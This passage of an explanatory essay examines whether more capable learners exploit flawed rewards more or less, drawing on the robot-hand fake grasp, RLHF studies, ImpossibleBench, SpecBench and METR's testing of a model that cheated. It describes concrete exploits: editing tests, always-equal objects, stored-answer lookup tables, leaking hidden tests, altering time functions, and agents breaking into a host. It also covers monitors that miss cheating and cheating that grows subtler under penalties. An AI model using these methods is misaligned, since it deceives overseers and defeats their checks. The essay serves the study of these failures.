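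### Verdicts for each objective

No verdict on the paused game has high confidence, because nobody has compared weaker and stronger learners on Tetris with a pause button and the same scoring. The scoring rules are clear enough to justify medium confidence in the verdicts for points and for not losing. Nobody has calculated whether a well-played game would score higher than a paused one under Murphy's original objective. It probably would, because the clocks run in both games but only the well-played one adds points and lines.

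| What the score rewards | Verdict for a stronger learner | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy's inferred orderings | Avoided, if its search can find how to clear lines | Low |
| Points, until the counter is full | Avoided | Medium |
| Points, once the counter is full | Indifferent | Medium |
| Not losing during a short session | Close to indifferent for a very good player | Medium |
| Never losing, with no time limit | Found faster | Medium |

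The last verdict assumes random pieces. For a learner that can influence the console's piece generator through its timing, confidence is low.

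## The robot hand that only appeared to grasp

The robot hand's reward came from people watching video, rather than from numbers in a game's memory as with the boat and the Tetris program. A more capable learner's behavior would therefore depend partly on what those people could see.

### How people's choices became a reward

OpenAI's post describes a repeating cycle. The agent acts, at first randomly. From time to time a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The software then fits a reward model, a neural network that predicts which behaviour people will prefer, and the agent trains on the model's predictions. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, made in under an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated experience.

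Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the details of the method. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors answered the average query in three to five seconds. If R_1 and R_2 are the total rewards that the model predicts for two clips, the model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

exp(R_1) / (exp(R_1) + exp(R_2)).

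The difference R_1 − R_2 is therefore the logarithm of the odds that people choose clip 1. If people prefer a hand that seems to hold the object over an empty hand nine times in ten, the fitted difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. If they cannot tell a fake grasp from a real one and choose each half the time, the difference is ln 1, or zero, so both earn the same reward.

The policy could have learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object without any notion of deceiving people. If the hand happened to line up with the object in a few early clips and people preferred those clips, the reward model would have scored that position higher from then on.

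OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people estimate depth, and says this "addressed this particular problem". It does not report how often the hand faked a grasp, how the behaviour developed over training, or whether the robot grasped anything after the lines were added.

Christiano and colleagues kept collecting new comparisons as the agent trained, because a reward model fitted only to early clips can go badly wrong. In Pong, one such model sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score, which led to extremely long rallies. New comparisons correct a reward model that has drifted away from people's judgments, but they don't help when those judgments are wrong. More clips of the robot hand from the same camera would have shown the same apparent grasp.

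### What a fooled judge is worth

The expected reward for a fake grasp is the probability that it fools the judge. But a robot has to learn a behaviour before it can get any reward from it, and a real grasp may take much longer to learn than a fake one.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a robot trains for 100 hours. If a behaviour takes h hours to learn and the judge then approves it with probability q, the average reward over the run is q(1 − h/100). The robot can learn a real grasp, which the judge always approves, or one of two fakes. In the crude fake, the hand hovers in front of the object, as it did in 2017. In the subtle fake, the fingers rest against the object at the right depth without gripping it.

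| Robot and judge | Real grasp | Crude fake | Subtle fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy robot, no depth cue | 100% after 80 hours: 0.20 | 90% after 10 hours: 0.81 | Out of reach |
| Skilled robot, no depth cue | 100% after 5 hours: 0.95 | 90% after 2 hours: 0.88 | 90% after 30 hours: 0.63 |
| Clumsy robot, white lines | 100% after 80 hours: 0.20 | 10% after 10 hours: 0.09 | Out of reach |
| Skilled robot, white lines, slippery object | 100% after 60 hours: 0.40 | 10% after 2 hours: 0.10 | 90% after 30 hours: 0.63 |

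The clumsy robot earns the most by hovering. A robot with better motor skill learns the real grasp so quickly that grasping earns more than hovering, even though the judge is no better. This happens only because the judge catches one fake in ten. If hovering fooled the judge every time, it would average 0.98 over the run, and the two behaviours would earn the same once the robot had learned both.

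With the white lines, the crude fake no longer works for either robot. The clumsy robot still needs 80 hours to learn the real grasp, and if it stopped practising sooner, it would end up with no useful behaviour.

In the last row, the object is hard to hold and the skilled robot can produce a subtle fake that usually passes despite the lines. The subtle fake then earns more over 100 hours. The real grasp would catch up at about 330 hours, because the judge still rejects one subtle fake in ten. But judges also reject some real successes. If this one approved only 85 per cent of real grasps, the subtle fake would earn more however long the robot trained.

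A learner moves towards whatever starts earning reward, without working out these averages in advance. Once it has a fake grasp that usually passes, it may never practise the real grasp enough to discover that the real one earns more.

### A larger learner with the same reward model

Nobody has repeated the grasping experiment with stronger robots, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was an early test of a similar question in language models. It examined how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before the results get worse. Collecting enough human opinions would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores, which they called gold, as the truth. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned to imitate it from most of those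 labels. The researchers then trained language models on the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning it followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are fitted constants and d measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before training. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α. With α = 1, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the best gold score from about 1.4 to 1.8. A better judge therefore allowed more optimization before the answers got worse.

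Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size made little difference to overoptimization, though they had expected the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger policy gave better answers to begin with and gained less from training.

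This counts against a simple rule that larger learners exploit a given judge more, but they tried only two sizes. They also write that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warn against extrapolating to models that are. In a footnote, they name the robot hand as an example of what their experiment leaves out. People watching the hand chose behaviour that only looked right, whereas the gold scores in their experiment were right by definition.

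A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), covers methods that train a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. It reports that smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. That fits the idea that stronger learners depend less on crude exploits, though it doesn't show what they do instead.

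### People who approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, again used human judges to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the general method that produced both the backflip and the fake grasp. They trained one language model to answer questions about long stories and defend its answers, and another to write programs. They then asked people to judge the models' work on 250 tasks before and after training. The 35 people who judged the story answers had three minutes for each task, and the 10 student programmers who judged the programs had ten minutes.

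After training, people approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more accurate. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers, counting only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model fitted to judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
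| Story questions, reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the programming task, the judges made more mistakes on the trained model's work even though they spent slightly longer on it. The model trained on the story task invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for correct answers, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused much of the effect.

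The models trained on substitutes for human opinion, but what they learned also worked on human judges who had played no part in the training. A robot that learns to fool a reward model might likewise fool a person watching the same video.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the experiment. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the story questions were given only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, not the story. The language model was given the story, but the software cut it off so early that in roughly 87 per cent of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to settle the question.

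Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chatbot preferences, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering and giving both models the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas the original training had left it near 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. With the newer model but the shortened story, accuracy again stayed near chance.

Chandna and colleagues write that there was no reward hacking even with the shortened story, because accuracy did not fall as reward rose. But accuracy also would not fall if a model became more persuasive while still guessing, and they did not repeat the part of the study in which people judged the answers. They also reran only one of the three versions, and they say they do not doubt the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

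*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They defend the limited information as realistic because people with little time cannot check a long document either. This fairly describes some human judging, but it doesn't explain why the language model should also lack the story.

The dispute matches the calculation above quite closely. Without the story, the model is like a robot that cannot grasp and the reward model is like a camera that cannot show depth, so persuasion was the only way left to earn reward. Once both had the story, the model could earn reward by answering correctly, and it learned to do so. The percentages for the story questions therefore come from a setup where the model had almost no honest way to earn reward and the judge had almost no way to check its answers. They do not show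 how much ordinary training on human feedback misleads people. The problem was less severe in the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and the reward came from running real tests.

### Four sizes of model and a careless score

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, a wider range than Gao and colleagues tested, to answer questions about images. The models were meant to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The outcome-only reward was based on the form of a response and strongly favoured refusals. The answer-aware reward also depended on whether the response contained keywords from a reference answer. An evidence-aware reward added a further keyword check, meant to test whether the model had used the image.

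A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the responses and labelled some as reward hacking, for instance when a model refused a harmless question or invented details of the image. The table gives the share labelled this way on questions with clear answers.

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
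| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models gamed every reward less than smaller ones did, whereas Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that gaming increased after reasoning training. But training with the outcome-only reward still made the 32-billion-parameter model worse. The judge rated 54.9 per cent of its answers as worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning, and its average score fell by 0.64 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.98 for the smallest model. With the answer-aware reward, the largest model improved slightly on average, although 26.4 per cent of its answers got worse.

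The percentages may have fallen because larger models kept more of their earlier good behaviour, or because they gamed the reward in ways that the judge was less likely to recognize. The judge belongs to the same family as the models it judged, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that its biases may affect the rates. People did not check the answers on a large scale.

The effect of model size also depended on the training algorithm. In an extreme test, the reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. The hacking rate fell from 67.2 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 45.5 per cent at 8 billion with the DAPO algorithm, but stayed at 67 to 68 per cent with RLOO.

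The evidence-aware reward did worse than the simpler answer-aware one at every size. Its extra keyword check was meant to improve the judge, but a model could satisfy it by mentioning objects without looking at the image properly. When Yao and colleagues replaced that check with a model that looked at the image, on a separate task about charts, hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. They credit the more reliable judge, but the task changed as well.

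### Robots judged by models

Robotics researchers now often use vision-language models, which take both images and text, to do what the human judges did in 2017. These models make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a robot full marks for placing a toy monkey on a towel when the final frame showed it still holding the monkey in the air. It also gave two points out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot trained on a model's verdicts in an assembly task. The model often reported success too early, and the robot learned to exploit those false reports and never solved the task.

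Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful recent experiment, reported in *CriticHack*. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a reward model called Robometer scored each attempt from eight video frames. At the start, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2 per cent of attempts and the upper one in 14.1 per cent.

After training on Robometer's scores, the robot succeeded 10.2 percentage points more often but also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. When Luo and colleagues used the simulator's record of the drawers as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong openings hardly changed.

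The trained policies also ran on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each kind of policy. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials before training, 24.2 per cent after training with Robometer, and 10.0 per cent after training on the simulator's record.

A developer could easily have missed this, because the success rate rose and the reward model looked accurate. Given a randomly chosen success and failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, that fell to 54 per cent, barely better than chance. Robometer's scores seem to depend on whether a drawer opens, but not much on which drawer the instruction names.

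### When an exploit grows alongside success

On average, Robometer scored a success at 0.64 and opening the wrong drawer at 0.61. Under the procedure used for the other cases, an exploit that scores lower than the intended behavior should eventually disappear if the learner can find that behavior. Here the robot opened the wrong drawer more often over time, because most of its attempts achieved nothing and scored far lower than either outcome.

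Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result for training that penalizes a policy for moving away from its starting point. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average reward of the outcomes it can replace.

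The averages are enough for a rough check. All attempts averaged 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt scored exactly the average for its type and 1/β = 2, the formula raises success from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong openings from 14 to 23 per cent. The measured results were 27 and 25 per cent. The value of 1/β was chosen to suit the example, but any moderate value raises both.

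A much weaker penalty would favour success in this simplified version, because 0.64 is more than 0.61. But real scores vary between attempts, and strong optimization concentrates on the highest ones. In a restricted version of the experiment, the highest-scoring behaviours were wrong openings, so training concentrated on them and success fell.

The rule can also predict what training will do. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar decoy. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that the robot would learn to stack the decoy in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent, and in the other two it eliminated them.

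The same experiments provide the best evidence that a better judge can remove an exploit. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues used the simulator to return every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, then had Robometer score the new images. These images showed the upper drawer partly open, as it had been at the start, so pulling it further open earned little. Such attempts averaged 0.19, compared with 0.27 for all attempts. In the drawer task, wrong openings then rose by only 1.9 points, within the margin of error, while success rose by 14.1. In the stacking arrangement with the most gaming, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8 per cent.

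These experiments compare different amounts of training, not robots of different sizes. With Robometer unchanged, wrong openings increased as the policy moved further from its starting point. The robot mostly repeated a mistake it already sometimes made, and its wrong openings did not have to become harder to see, so the increase is not yet evidence of a subtler exploit.

### Grasps that exist only in a predicted video

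Some robots now practise inside a learned world model, a network that predicts what the camera would show after each action. This saves time on real robots but creates another way to earn false approval. In 2017, the camera showed a real scene from a misleading angle, whereas a world model can show an object rising in the robot's grip when the same movements would have left a real object on the table. *WoVR* (2026) warns that such prediction errors accumulate during a run and that a policy can exploit them.

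*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) tries to catch these imaginary successes by generating a second video. A vision-language model judges both videos, and the software discards the attempt if the second appears to fail. If each video independently had a 30 per cent chance of showing an imaginary success, both would show one only 9 per cent of the time. But an error that the world model makes every time would pass both checks. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead estimates how unreliable each predicted run is and gives doubtful runs less influence on training. The paper acknowledges that its hand-designed signs of unreliability may miss some kinds of error.

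A policy that searches more widely would plausibly find more of these errors, but none of the three compares weaker and stronger learners with the same world model and judge.

### A verdict for each judge

The robot hand's rewards for a fake or a real grasp are mostly guesswork, because nobody measured how often people approved either one. The table gives verdicts for a more capable robot trained on people's choices, as the original was in 2017.

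| What the judge can see | What improves in the robot | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No depth cue, but catches some fakes | Motor skill | Avoided | Low |
| No depth cue, and never catches a fake | Any kind of capability | Indifferent | Medium |
| White lines that expose the crude fake | Motor skill, enough to learn the real grasp | Avoided | Medium |
| White lines, with the real grasp still hard to learn | Search, perception or training time | Made subtler | Low |

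The second verdict gets medium confidence because, under those conditions, the formula for fitting the reward model gives both grasps the same reward. The third relies on OpenAI's report that the lines addressed the problem, which suggests that the crude fake no longer earned enough reward to be worth learning. The last verdict is the most worrying, and the evidence for it is indirect. Wen and colleagues showed that people approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, but the model had little chance of being right on the story questions.

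Luo and colleagues measured both the rewards and the behaviour of the drawer and stacking robots before and after training, so we can be highly confident that more training against an unchanged Robometer makes these robots act on the wrong object more often in the arrangements that the rule flags. A similar test for the hand would train robots of different abilities in front of the same fixed camera and use contact sensors, hidden from the judge, to record which robots really held the object.

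## Programs that tamper with their tests

Programmers check software with tests, short programs that run it and examine its output. GenProg, the evolutionary repair program, favours altered copies of the software that pass more tests. Lehman and colleagues report that when MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output numbers were in order, so a version that returned an empty list passed. A check that the output held the same numbers as the input would have caught it.

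The way GenProg edits programs probably helped it find this exploit. *A Data-to-Product Multimodal Conceptual Framework to Achieve Automated Software Evolution* (2024) explains that GenProg only reuses statements already in the faulty program. A real repair therefore requires the right statement to exist somewhere in the program and to be inserted in the right place, whereas cutting a routine short takes only a small edit.

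A correct sorting program would also have passed every test, so it would have earned the same score as the exploit. The verdict for the empty list is therefore "indifferent". GenProg was capable of doing better, but it kept the first solution it found. Lehman and colleagues write that in all these projects the researchers eventually got properly debugged programs, once they had closed the loopholes. A modern language model asked to fix a sorting routine would almost certainly write a correct one, because it was trained on a great many of them.

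When an evolved program deleted the answer files, every candidate received a perfect score. A correct program would have earned the same score, but it is much harder to evolve than one that deletes the files. More search would probably have produced the deletion sooner. Further search after that would not have helped, because selection cannot favor better programs when all candidates score the same.

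### Fitted code, interference and hidden cheating

Modern coding agents have many more ways to pass tests without doing the job, and greater capability affects these ways differently. Some agents write fitted code, which gives the right outputs on the tests they can see and fails elsewhere, as the empty list did. Others interfere with the tests or the scoring program, as the file-deleting candidate did. Fitted code or interference is hidden cheating when the people or programs watching the agent don't notice it. This depends on the observer as well as the agent, so a better observer can detect cheating that was previously hidden.

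### Code fitted to the visible tests

*SpecBench* asks agents to build 30 substantial programs. The reference solutions range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations to work. The benchmark measures reward hacking as the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates.

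The experimenters found larger gaps in longer programs, as well as smaller gaps in stronger models. Each tenfold increase in length added about 27 percentage points to the 90th-percentile gap, the level that only one run in ten exceeded. Length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

The agent Codex produced the plainest exploit when asked to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each input and printed the stored answer. This passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, it had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the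 visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The software managing the search selected the table because it ranked candidates by visible score.

A stronger agent would need the table less. *SpecBench* also tested a much larger compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision. It passed 45 of the 46 visible tests (97.8 per cent), about as many as the table. A perfect compiler could pass all 46, but so could a more complete table. Better programming therefore removes the table's advantage, though it can't make a genuine compiler score higher than a complete table.

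More search did not reliably close the gap. As the search continued, the typical gap stayed above zero under all three strategies used to manage the agents, and the worst gaps often grew. In an earlier study in the same paper, agents had to speed up small routines for graphics processors and were scored on how fast each routine ran in isolation. After 10 steps, the score had improved but performance on a realistic workload had not in 26.4 per cent of tasks. After 100 steps, this was true of 57.8 per cent.

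Two other remedies had mixed results. In the earlier study, prompting agents to review their own work for signs of reward hacking cut the rate of hacking on the graphics routines from 78.5 per cent to about 60 per cent in the two best of four arrangements. The other two did not help, and one of the two that helped raised the rate on a set of algorithm problems from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent. In the main benchmark, the experimenters added visible tests that combined features. The gap in the database task fell from 35 points to 9, or about one of the task's 11 hidden tests, but the gap in the compiler task grew by 25 points.

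### When a failed hidden test is an honest mistake

A program can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones without cheating. The next table compares two hypothetical programmers who write each feature separately and make occasional mistakes. The weaker one gets each feature right 98 per cent of the time and gets any given pair of features to work together 90 per cent of the time. For the stronger one, these figures are 99 and 98 per cent. A test of three features involves three pairs, so the weaker programmer passes it with probability 0.98³ × 0.9³, or about 69 per cent. A test of five features involves ten pairs.

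| Programmer | Visible tests, one feature | Hidden tests, three features | Hidden tests, five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 98% | 69% | 32% |
| Stronger | 99% | 91% | 78% |

Neither programmer cheats, but their results look like those in *SpecBench*. The visible scores are almost equal, the stronger programmer has the smaller gap, and the gap grows when more features have to work together, as they do in longer programs.

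The experimenters' inspection of the programs supports this explanation. They found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that worked alone but did not share information. For this reason, one database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. The compiler built under human supervision had a gap of 14.5 points, although nobody had developed it against this benchmark. More than 40 of its roughly 50 failures were on tests of whether it rejected invalid programs, which its developers had never tested, so it is a stretch to call that reward hacking. The measure can also err in the other direction, since compilers that did not work at all had a gap of zero.

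The study of graphics routines has a similar weakness. If a routine takes up 2 per cent of a program's running time, even a perfect improvement saves only 2 per cent, which ordinary variation between runs could hide.

Specification gaming does not require intent, so a database program that passes its tests without working still counts. The gap is a reasonable measure of how far the visible tests overrate a program. It shrinks in stronger models, which is good evidence that they build better software but much weaker evidence about what they would do with a task they could not complete. A table of stored answers is most useful for passing the tests in that situation.

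### Tests that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided the problem of honest mistakes by using tasks that agents could pass only by breaking the rules. They altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. In one version they changed a single expected answer, and in the other they added a test that required a different result from the same input. The instructions told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong.

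The table gives the share of tasks that models passed after Zhong and colleagues changed one answer. All 349 tasks came from real software projects.

| Model | Passed by cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |

With contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 per cent. Models cheated much less on short contest problems, with a rate of 2.9 per cent for GPT-5 when one answer was changed. Zhong and colleagues conclude that more capable models generally cheat more, though Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, weaker Sonnet 3.7.

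These rates count both tampering with the tests and writing code to fit them. When the tests contradicted each other, the Claude models cheated mainly by editing them. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Sometimes they edited the tests or made an object that counted as equal to anything, and sometimes they wrote code that recognized a particular test or changed its answer based on how many times it had run.

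The rates also combine willingness to cheat with the ability to succeed at it. To pass, a model usually has to complete the rest of the task as well as get round the faulty test. Suppose two models both try to get round the test half the time, but one can complete the rest of the task in 40 per cent of cases and the other in 80 per cent. Their cheating rates will be 20 and 40 per cent, although they are equally willing to cheat. This difference in ability could explain some of the apparent rise in cheating among more capable models.

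The effect of difficulty fits this explanation. Models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. Honest work always fails on these tasks, so extra difficulty only makes the cheating harder to complete. In the text games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, where extra difficulty made honest play fail more often, models cheated more as the games got harder.

Instructions sometimes affected cheating more than the choice of model did. On the contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time with looser instructions and 1 per cent with the strictest. The loosest instructions asked the model both to follow the description and to pass every test, which was impossible, so passing the tests was not clearly disobedient. On the larger software tasks, stricter wording only reduced GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 per cent. Letting the agent end the task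 by asking for human help reduced it further, from 54 to 9 per cent, and reduced o3's from 49 to 12, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. None of these changes made a model more or less capable.

### The size at which models learn to cheat

Beigi and colleagues trained models on a gameable score, unlike the earlier experiments, and repeated their experiment with models of different sizes. A submission could fool their tests with an object that compares as equal to anything, a program that exits early, or a file that changes how the tests run. They counted a submission as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on these tests and almost nothing on a complete set.

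After the same amount of training, hacks made up 8 per cent of submissions from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 per cent from one with 7 billion and 65 per cent from one with 14 billion. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families all reached 45 to 50 per cent, so the result does not depend on one company's design. Beigi and colleagues call the pattern "threshold-like", but three sizes are too few to show where a threshold lies, and the smallest model might have learned to cheat with longer training.

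The rewards help explain the increase. The tasks were contest problems, and even the 14-billion-parameter model passed the complete tests only about half the time at its best. An exploit can pass the gameable tests on problems the model cannot solve, so models large enough to learn the exploits could earn marks they would otherwise have missed. A model that could solve every problem would earn full marks either way, so training would neither favour nor discourage cheating.

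Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes partway through training. The model moved to the remaining one, which then accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of its hacks.

As in the list-sorting task described earlier, the model learned to identify its exploits as wrong. On a fixed set of hacks, the share it treated as correct solutions fell from 82 per cent at step 40 to 14 per cent at step 200.

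### When cheating hides how capable a model is

Cheating can distort the measures of strength used to compare weaker and stronger models. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

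| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success, and 60 per cent (three out of five) if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating. The first rate puts the time horizon below 16 hours, and the other two put it above. Without cheating, the model could have completed somewhere between 30 and 80 per cent of the tasks, but we can't tell from these results where in that range it would fall.

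METR does not consider any of its three estimates robust. It also discloses that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol's 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. This ranking counts every instance of Sol's cheating as a failure, so it may underrate Sol. The ranking might suggest that Sol cheats more than models of equal or greater ability, but if Sol could have completed many of those tasks honestly, it is a stronger model that also cheats more.

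The comparison also depends on the choice of tasks, because a model that looks comparatively honest on one set can try to cheat in most attempts on another. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an earlier METR report in which Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

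Interference has also become more elaborate. In 2025, METR found that o3 had altered the function that reports the time in order to fool a scoring program, as Zhong and colleagues recount. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. Rogero says they were apparently trying to cheat on their tests. Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk, who investigated the incident for METR in August 2026, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The incident is an example of what capable agents can do to learn about a scorer, but a single incident does not show how often stronger models would do the same.

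### Separating better training from greater capability

If a new model cheats less than the one before it, greater capability may not be the reason, because the developer has usually changed the training as well. Developers often publish their own measurements in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and known faults, but these measurements can be difficult to compare. Zhong and colleagues note that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1 included a set of impossible tasks but did not disclose how the company had built or scored them. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether a lower rate of cheating reflects better behaviour, different instructions or an easier test.

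Outside comparisons point to differences between companies' models. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, cheating generally rose with capability, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one, while OpenAI's models showed less improvement. Rogero cites a report by Cursor, a maker of coding software, which also found that more capable models generally cheated more, with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception. Neither exception would be expected if capability alone determined how often models cheat. Training is a likely explanation, though differences in tasks and agent software may also have contributed.

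Beigi and colleagues come closest to separating the effects of model size and training. When they kept the training method fixed and used larger models, cheating rose. In another experiment, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model and replaced the gameable tests with the complete ones partway through. Its cheating rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent. Its ability to recognize and explain exploits, measured by direct questions, hardly changed.

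When the experimenters brought back the gameable tests, frequent cheating returned after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The better score had changed the model's behavior without removing what it had learned. If a new model cheats less, the reason could likewise be that its developers corrected the score, and the cheating might return if someone trained the model on another faulty score.

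Another way to change behaviour without reducing capability is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that exploiting the score is acceptable, so that using an exploit does not teach it to disobey. Rogero says this is more successful than ordinary training on human feedback, but that its effect is poorly understood and has gaps. Rogero also cites a benchmark by Thaman in which models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder ones. A falling rate of cheating on standard tasks may therefore not carry over to harder ones, as in the Tetris section's invented example.

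### Cheating that is hard to see

Rogero reports that penalizing visible cheating during training can produce cheating that is less visible, the pattern labelled "made subtler" in the procedure. A fall in the measured rate of cheating may therefore mean that the model cheats less or that the monitor misses more. Suppose a model cheats in 20 per cent of attempts and a monitor catches 60 per cent of the cheating, so the developer measures a rate of 12 per cent. If the next model cheats just as often but the monitor catches only 30 per cent of the cheating, the measured rate halves to 6 per cent.

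Monitors miss a good deal of cheating. Zhong and colleagues gave two language models records of successful cheating and asked them to identify it. On contest problems the monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent. On the larger software tasks Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 per cent, and the stronger Claude Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 per cent. In one case that a monitor missed, an agent explained its incorrect code as a way to stay compatible with older software. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

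The monitor results show that a stronger judge can catch more cheating, but they do not show whether stronger agents are harder to catch. Testing this would require running agents of different strengths under the same monitor, with an independent measure of how often each one cheated. Tasks that are impossible to pass honestly would provide that measure, because every pass is a cheat.

Developers may not be able to detect the problem from ordinary performance scores either. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports experiments that trained language models in four environments with deliberate loopholes. One loophole let a model alter its own recorded score. In some cases, normal performance held steady or improved while the exploit became more common.

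METR found Sol's obvious faults reassuring in one respect, reasoning that if OpenAI and outside testers could detect cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, they would probably also have detected more dangerous tendencies. METR adds that it could become more concerned if future models show far fewer faults, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

METR says pre-release evaluations cannot rule that out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Until outsiders have that access, a decline in visible cheating is reassuring only to the extent that there are other reasons to trust the monitor.

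### Verdicts for fitted code, interference and hidden cheating

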